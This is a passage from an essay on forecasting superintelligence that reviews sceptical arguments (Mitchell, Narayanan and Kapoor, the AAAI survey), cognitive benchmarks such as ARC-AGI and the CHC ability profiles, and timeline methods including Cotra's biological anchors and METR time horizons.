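If the data can follow any such distribution, the theorem is sound but unsurprising. It shows that some simple functions can't be learned quickly from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "image labels" to show how little this reveals about a particular task. The same steps would then prove that no machine can feasibly learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. They would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average.

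Human data is highly structured. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs are full of edges, surfaces and objects. A learner whose built-in assumptions suit such patterns can succeed where a blind search would take far too long.

A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including ones designed to be impossible to reverse. If someone encrypted messages by hand, no learner could work out the rule from the results alone. Guerzhoy replies that people do such work with pen and paper, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps may have an easier task. Without those steps, the task can become unnatural, such as predicting messages encrypted with a secret key that is missing from the data. Nobody could learn to do that, but he doesn't consider it an interesting problem. He adds that computer code may already exist for the procedures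 people follow.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is easy to learn, and nobody else has proved it either. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that something can be possible in principle and hopeless in practice. But even if their theorem were repaired, it would be a limited argument against superintelligence. Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people using examples of their behaviour, whereas AlphaZero surpassed people at chess and Go without imitating anyone, and whole brain emulation would start from brain tissue as well as behaviour.

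Van Rooij repeated her advice to her own field after the rebuttal, warning psychologists in a 2026 article with Olivia Guest against using AI models as shortcuts to understanding the mind. That advice can be good even if the theorem fails, because a system may solve a problem differently from the way people do.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes AI's repeated cycles of confident prediction and disappointment to four mistakes in how researchers think about intelligence. She does not claim that machine intelligence far beyond human level is impossible.

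Mitchell argues that it is a mistake to treat success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She cites Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison suited chess programs, which could only play chess. It suits current language models less well, since a single model can write software, summarise a contract and help with a proof. This breadth is some evidence of progress that earlier systems lacked, though it doesn't guarantee that current methods will lead to general intelligence.

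Another mistake is to assume that what people find hard is also hard for machines. Mitchell cites Hans Moravec's observation from the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match one-year-olds at perception and movement. When DeepMind's researchers called Go the most challenging of classic games, Gary Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for AI. The events of 2026 fit Mitchell's point well, as AI has produced new mathematics while robots still struggle to handle cups. But her point gives no reason to expect slow progress on the things people find hard, so someone who accepted it in 2021 could still have been badly surprised.

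Mitchell takes her third fallacy from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 of "wishful mnemonics". Programmers would call a part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. Benchmarks have the same problem, because a program can do well on a test of "reading comprehension" without being able to do most of what that phrase suggests. Similar caution applies to Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26% of its research, since the word suggests a scientist in charge of a project, while the measure allowed for human supervision. The remedy is to look at what the system did. This sometimes makes an achievement look smaller, though the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on how people describe the process that found it.

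The last is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell thinks human thought depends on the body and is bound up with emotions, social life and a sense of self. She therefore doubts forecasts that compare a computer's power with a brain's. She also doubts that a machine could be superintelligent while lacking common sense about what people want. This is a more cautious form of Dreyfus's later argument, and it faces the same difficulty, which is that systems without bodies keep getting better at work that was thought to need the whole person.

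All four are mistakes in arguments for early dates. Removing a bad argument for 2030 leaves the date unknown, and concluding that it must be late would be another fallacy. They are most useful as a checklist and least useful against forecasts based on measured trends, which don't depend on most of these assumptions.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will keep improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while remaining under human control.

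"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, each with its own limits on how fast it can go. Factory owners who first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came nearly forty years later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and hospitals have good reason to move slowly. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis turned out to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it often flagged cases that staff already suspected.

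Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that intelligence is a scale on which AI will pass people and keep rising. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world. In their view, people have gained power mostly through tools and institutions rather than better brains, and future people will have AI among their tools. They expect few tasks to be like chess, where human limits let machines do much better than people. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting elections, because so much of the outcome is chance.

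In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 14 models for qualities that an average score hides, such as whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. A company can't leave its payroll to an agent that makes mistakes one time in ten without warning. The tested models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, so the study needs repeating, but it helps explain how capability can grow much faster than use.

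Supporters of a faster timetable reasonably reply that an AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories before it uses its own models for research, and can adopt a new one the day training ends. If AI research is the work that matters most, the institutions slowest to adopt AI may have little effect on when superintelligence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that research has slow steps of its own, as critics of recursive self-improvement also argue.

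The objection that intelligence has no single scale is correct, but it doesn't undermine Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which can be checked one field at a time. A system that far outperformed people at physics, law and engineering would qualify in those fields even if no number could express its overall intelligence. A stronger objection is that many fields leave little room to improve on good human teams. This has to be tested field by field, and it looks plausible for elections but wrong for mathematics.

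### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Doubts about the main route are common within the field. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by a panel of researchers on the future of AI research, together with a survey. The panel reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The 475 respondents volunteered, so they were not a random sample of AI researchers. About two-thirds were from universities, and at most a small share worked at the few companies that train the largest models.

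The statement contains no date, so the figure doesn't show that three-quarters of experts think AGI is far off, though people often cite it that way. The 76% would include both a researcher who expected someone to discover the missing method in 2027 and build AGI in 2029 and one who thought AGI impossible. The result is also compatible with the 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047.

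"Current approaches" is also vague. In early 2025, some respondents may have taken it to mean larger models trained on more text, while others may have included the reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that have driven much of the progress since. The survey is good evidence that researchers expected new ideas to be necessary, but it doesn't show how many they expected or how long finding them would take.

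### How much scepticism the evidence allows

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams tries to work out which doubts remain reasonable. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams leans towards "responsible scepticism", which rejects the timetable without denying what AI can already do, and he counts Narayanan among its defenders.

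The standard rules out anyone who dismisses current systems as fancy autocomplete or assumes that human abilities have mysterious causes no machine could reproduce. Williams notes that in the same week a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others had since verified it independently. This result is hard to reconcile with van Rooij's description of AI systems as decoys, unless "decoy" means only that they don't think as people do.

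Williams knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective. He thinks the good objections show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and its effects more gradual than enthusiasts expect. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the enthusiasts might be right, and that public decisions should give this possibility great weight.

One of his general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so a claim that the largest transformation in history will happen within a few years needs extraordinary evidence. That is a sensible starting point, but it can't settle whether the claim is true. Suppose a sceptic gives the claim a 1% chance and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She should raise her estimate to about 17%. Someone who started at 10% should reach about 69% on the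 same evidence. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. Different starting points would be enough to produce that disagreement, even if everyone reasoned correctly from there.

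## What cognitive tests show about the abilities machines still lack

People with different views can still agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. Tests based on theories of human cognition provide some of the most useful evidence on whether present systems lack something that more training won't supply, because several of the tests' designers predicted what would be hard for machines.

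### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet created the best known of these tests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. AlphaZero became superb at chess by playing millions of practice games, but its results are little evidence of how quickly it would learn a game nobody had prepared it for.

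His formula, slightly simplified, is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\Big[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\,\Big]$$

- $T$ is a task, and the average covers every task in a chosen range.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value people place on solving it.
- $C$ is a course of training that gets the learner to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. A learner that often fails therefore scores less.
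- $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the simplest program that would have worked in training needs a lot of changes to work in the test.
- $P$ stands for priors, or how much of the solution the learner had before it started.
- $E$ is experience, or how much new and relevant information the learner received in training.

Suppose two learners with priors of 0.2 master a task with a $GD$ of 0.6. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2. The second needs to hear most things several times, so its experience is 1.3 and its fraction is 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.3), or 0.4. They end up equally skilled, but by the formula the first is three times as intelligent on this task.

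Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the shortest possible programs and no general method can find those. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he thinks comparisons make sense only for tasks that matter to people.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. This matters for superintelligence because a machine could far surpass people in nearly every field and still do badly on Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, if its developers had used enormous amounts of data to train each skill.

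### One small puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made from coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and its output, followed by a new input for which the solver must draw the output exactly. The original set had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. A simple puzzle in this style might use grids of five rows and five columns:

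1. Blue fills the column at the right edge, and there is one red cell at the left end of row 2. In the output, the red cell has moved along its row to column 4, next to the blue.
2. Blue fills the column at the left edge. A red cell in row 4 moves from column 4 to column 2.
3. Blue fills the bottom row. Two red cells, one above the other in column 3, move from rows 1 and 2 to rows 3 and 4.

Together, the three examples suggest that red moves towards blue until they touch. The first alone suggests that red moves right, but the second rules that out. In the test grid, blue fills the top row and three red cells form an L, with two in column 2 (rows 4 and 5) and one in column 3 (row 5). Most people would slide the whole L up two rows.

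The examples also fit a second rule equally well, in which each red cell slides on its own and the L ends up upside down. People prefer the first rule because they expect objects to hold together. Chollet lists the expectations his puzzles rely on, which concern objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Some developmental psychologists call these core knowledge and think people are born with them. The puzzles require no language or schooling, so a solver gains little from having read more.

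### From 3% to 95%

For several years, scores on the ARC puzzles were good evidence that scaling alone was not enough. A program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations won the first contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%. By early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score had risen only to about 34%. Scores climbed faster once systems adapted to each puzzle, either by training briefly on its examples or by reasoning at length before they answered.

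Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize to run the contests, and it released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Language models without extra reasoning scored 0%, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) said this kind of gap doesn't close spontaneously through "scaling up". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. Many teams used a loop that repeatedly revised a program for each puzzle. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95%.

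| Test | Date | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | about 20% | Program search |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2024 | about 34% | Best system at the time |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | 55.5% | Best contest entry |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3% | Best reasoning model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | 24% | Best contest entry |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95% | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's own figure) |
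| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra (standard harness) |

The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores doesn't prove that models became efficient learners. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code for the cells, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although nobody had given it the code or mentioned ARC. ARC Prize's launch paper for the next test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), takes this as a strong sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the checked solutions, millions of times over. Chollet's formula would count that practice as experience and lower the intelligence score, but the leaderboard percentage isn't adjusted for it.

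### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a handful of actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. ARC Prize kept most of the games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

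A level's score depends on how many actions the player needs:

$$S = \min\Big(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\Big)^2$$

Here $h$ is the number of actions a typical successful person took and $a$ is the number the machine took. If $h$ is 10, a machine that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The best model at launch may therefore have scored 0.5% by finishing some easy levels with far more actions than a person took, rather than by completing one game in 200.

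ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but that figure is for its testers as a group. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted the game if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. That score used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries information from one move to the next. With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness passes on only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the history when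 it gets too long.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

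With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this was 34 points above its best score on the standard harness. Keeping earlier thoughts evidently mattered more than thinking longer before each move. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, as many reports did. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

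The adapter gives a fairer comparison between Astra and the human testers, because the testers could remember their own thoughts. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike and shows how well a model decides what to write down, which is a real skill. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official 30.16%, but nobody has independently verified the company's score.

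On the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By Chollet's standard this is the most impressive result in the series, because the number of actions measures how much experience the system needed with something new. Astra also wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation it invented as it played. But it cost far more than people did. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 a game plus $5 for each one they finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for the earlier tests, found that systems of similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

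Astra's success covers a narrow range. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and half of the human attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, judges to be more intelligent than the earlier version but less useful in many ways. That is one blogger's impression, but nobody has established how well a high ARC score predicts performance at work.

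### Profiles of many abilities

One kind of puzzle can't show which other abilities models lack, so in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory from a century of test results by working out which skills tend to go together. For example, people who can remember long strings of digits usually do well on other tests of short-term memory. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would match a well-educated adult.

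| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

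The unevenness of the scores matters more than the totals. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, which is another form of the continual-learning problem. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers hide this weakness by giving models a very long context, much as the adapter did for Astra. They also chose to weight the abilities equally, so a system could score 90 without being able to form lasting memories, though few employers would consider a person with that deficit 90% as useful as a colleague without it.

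Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the later ARC results suggest that the score for new problems would be higher now. Those results give much less reason to expect a higher score for long-term storage, because Astra's memory of a game was held in its context and its weights did not change.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The paper proposes giving private tests of all ten to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the share of people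 each system beats.

The paper by Burnell and colleagues profiles three imaginary systems but has no results for real ones. They also say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. These gaps make it hard to say what machines lack, since the most widely used benchmarks concentrate on abilities that are easier to test. Burnell and colleagues would test whole systems, including the software around the model (the harness). They accept the drawback that a model could seem to become more intelligent just because someone gave it better software.

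### A child's words and a machine's

None of these tests measures how much data a model needed before the test began. A child who hears 20,000 words a day takes nearly 14 years to hear 100 million, the upper estimate of what people need to learn a language. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take the same child 1.5 million years to hear.

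The BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, test how much of this text models need. Researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, much of it from transcribed speech and children's books. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Alex Warstadt, Aaron Mueller and colleagues report that the best entries scored higher on the contest's tests of grammar and some language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. Those entries used an improved network design. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy material first, but this mostly failed.

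A network can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a teenager has heard, by going over the same text far more often than any child could. In the 2024 contest, entries that used more compute generally did better, so compute can make up for some of the missing data. But no model trained on only 100 million words can yet hold a conversation, explain a joke and plan a journey as a 13-year-old can.

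Word counts also leave out everything a child sees, hears and touches. This sensory experience surely helps, though children who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently. In the 2024 contest's track for models that learned from pictures as well as text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models, so adding pictures is evidently not enough by itself, at least with present methods.

### Whether evolution did part of the training

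A better objection from supporters of scaling is that evolution shaped the brain a child is born with over hundreds of millions of years, so it may be unfair to compare one childhood with a machine's whole training.

The small size of the genome limits how much knowledge we can inherit, since it could hold only about 0.5% of Chinchilla's weights at two bytes each. Chollet adds that natural selection passes on information very slowly, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for long periods. We could have inherited the knowledge that objects don't vanish, but not English or the rules of a game invented last year. He also thinks we share most of this core knowledge with other primates, which don't learn languages as children do.

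However, evolution could have found a very good way of learning, which might take up little space. Chollet would not treat this as a head start to be subtracted from a person's score, because he regards the way a mind learns as its intelligence. On that view, the objection explains why children learn efficiently, but it also implies that machines lack something children have.

A fairer comparison between human and machine learning treats pretraining as the counterpart of evolution and childhood together, then tests how a trained model and an adult each handle something new. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this, and Astra needed fewer actions on it than people did. Outsiders can't tell how many similar games Astra had practised, which weakens the comparison. Even so, the claim that large models can't learn quickly after training is now hard to defend for short tasks with clear rules. The claim that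 they need far too much data beforehand still stands.

### What each camp expected

Supporters of scaling expected scores to keep rising, and they did. But the long plateau on the first ARC test should have surprised them, because a 10,000-fold increase in scale raised scores so little. Scores improved when developers added reinforcement learning and reasoning at test time, which vindicates scaling only if the term includes these methods.

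Many cognitive scientists expected the plateau and the need for large amounts of data, but the later rise was faster than they expected. In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* described neural networks' persistent difficulty with ARC as "precisely what the present analysis predicts", but six months later most of that difficulty had gone. Peter Carruthers's 2002 claim that such networks could not explain learning from a single example, which Rothschild also quotes, has held up no better. Still, the notation Astra invented for objects and rules looks a lot like the symbolic models these researchers said a mind would need.

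ARC Prize now says it was wrong to expect that machines would need many more actions than people even in the games they solved. Researchers who emphasise learning from experience can cite the difference between the harnesses as evidence that an agent must carry what it learns from one step to the next. But they had less reason to expect a system built on human text to learn unfamiliar games so efficiently. LeCun's supporters can reply that coloured cells with fixed rules are much simpler than a real setting such as a kitchen.

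A decisive test would have to last much longer than these games. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, and nearly reached that of ARC-AGI-3 in six months. Chollet suggested in 2019 that examiners should train a system on one game and then measure how much practice it needs on related games that its developers have never seen. Examiners could apply the same idea to a whole profession, inventing its instruments, customs and records only after developers have frozen their model. The model and a group of adults would get the same lessons, chances to take notes and months of practice. Examiners would count the lessons each needed, include decisions that no program can mark, and later test whether each had kept the old skills after learning new ones.

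If models matched people on these tests, it would be hard to argue that they lack an ability that matters for most work. If each larger model failed in the same way while a system that learns differently succeeded, the critics would have found the ingredient they say is missing. Neither result would explain why children need so few words to learn language. To find out, researchers would need to continue the experiment the BabyLM contests have started, training models on the sights, sounds and words a child receives and limiting how often the models may go over them.

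## How arrival dates are calculated and why they differ by decades

Nobody has yet run cognitive tests that last for months, so forecasters rely on what they can measure or on what experts believe. Some compare the compute that machines receive with the compute the brain needed. Others extend a trend in test scores, simulate how AI speeds up its own research, or ask many people and combine their answers. These methods have produced dates from 2027 to 2116.

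### Comparing machines with the brain

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known brain-based forecast. She estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her biological anchors are six guesses at how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms.

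| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | It takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as demanding to run as a brain gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes up to 12 days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes up to 32 years | 15% |
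| Genome | The network has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all animals' nervous systems have ever performed | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, Carlsmith's central figure, performs $10^{24}$ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is about $10^{41}$ operations, which is $10^{17}$ times as much. The network anchors lie between these two and rise with the wait for feedback, because a model that gets feedback on a plan only after a week uses a week of computing for each lesson. Chinchilla's training took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, over half the lifetime figure, and the result was far below human level, so Cotra seems right to give the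 lifetime anchor little weight.

She spread the probability for each anchor over several powers of ten and combined the results using the weights. Then she estimated the largest training run anyone would pay for in each future year, given falling chip prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. If 30% of the combined distribution lies below the estimate for 2040, the forecast gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, her report's median was 2050.

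In 2022 Cotra moved her own median arrival date to 2040 and raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now set a lower threshold, AI that could automate AI research, because she expected it to lead soon to the remaining capabilities. She also thought training with quick feedback was more likely to be enough to produce such AI.

The 2020 report seems to have been most wrong about algorithms. It assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, making training about 16 times as efficient in a decade. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues use, training would become about 59,000 times as efficient. Tom Davidson built a model that kept Cotra's approach to the compute requirement but let AI speed up research along the way. Its first estimate was 2040. With newer data on compute and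 algorithms, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected this approach in 2021, arguing that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs tells us little about how much the other needs. The AI Futures Project thinks such forecasts have done surprisingly well, but it now prefers to estimate how much compute is needed from what AI systems can already do.

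### How METR measures a time horizon

For that purpose most forecasters turn to METR's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR gets round the short life of individual benchmarks. METR puts tasks from several tests on one scale, human working time:

1. Skilled people do each task while METR times them. In the original set, the shortest tasks were single steps of software work that took 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems meant to fill eight hours.
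2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Both figures fit $k = 1$, because $1/(1 + 4/16) = 0.8$.

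In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. If the curve held that far, Mythos would reach 95% only on tasks up to about 50 minutes long, and 99% only on tasks up to about 10 minutes. An employer who can't easily spot a failed attempt would care much more about those figures than about the 16-hour figure.

### Projecting the trend

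A forecaster projects when a horizon will reach a target by counting the doublings still needed and multiplying by the time each one takes. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the more recent trend was much faster. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave median estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for the doubling time.

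A working month is about 167 hours, so from 16 hours the number of doublings is

$$\log_2 \frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4$$

A working year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings away. Requiring 80% reliability lowers the starting point to 4 hours, which adds 2 doublings. The starting date for the calculations below is April 2026.

| Target | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
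| Working month, 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| Working year, 50% success | 7.0 | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |
| Working month, 80% success | 5.4 | 22 months (early 2028) | 38 months (mid-2029) |
| Working year, 80% success | 9.0 | 36 months (spring 2029) | 63 months (mid-2031) |

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) said AI was unlikely to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. At the faster rate, AI is now projected to reach it only a month or two after that date.

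The starting point is uncertain. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in the spring. Measuring a model's horizon well requires both tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the faster rate. The modelling mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March hardly affects the dates, because the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

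The rate could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that at least one of three things must be true: the benchmarks can be solved without AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI will come in the late 2020s. Its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base and would soon be using a large share of their compute for it.

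Growth in the time horizon had not clearly slowed by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements that included much longer tasks added by METR. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays figures from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Starting from 16 hours in April, the horizon would reach 40 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra, if it doubled every four months, but not until January 2027 if it doubled every seven. This favours the faster rate, though "about a week" is imprecise and the new tasks may not be equivalent to the old ones.

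A statistical study suggests that doubling the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Models made the easier gain in 2023 and 2024, so trends that include those years probably exaggerate the pace of progress. The projections above start from tasks well over 30 minutes long.

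### Whether a horizon measured on tests applies at work

The tasks METR can time and mark automatically are an unusual sample of work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences from ordinary work that METR itself acknowledges. The tasks don't involve other people or agents, few limit the resources a worker may use, and few punish mistakes. For example, a programmer asked to speed up a payment system in a test is done when the program runs fast enough, but at work she also has to ask the fraud team what she may change, and a mistake could charge customers twice. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people.

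METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are two tasks among many, but designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so the results bear directly on how soon AI could take over that research.

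Naam argues that the charts mislead even about software. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he finds horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. Forecasts based on METR's scale imply values 33 to 41 times as long. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, a horizon of one working month would be 9.3 doublings away. At METR's doubling times, it would arrive between late 2029 and early 2032, and Naam thinks real horizons are growing more slowly than METR's doubling times imply.

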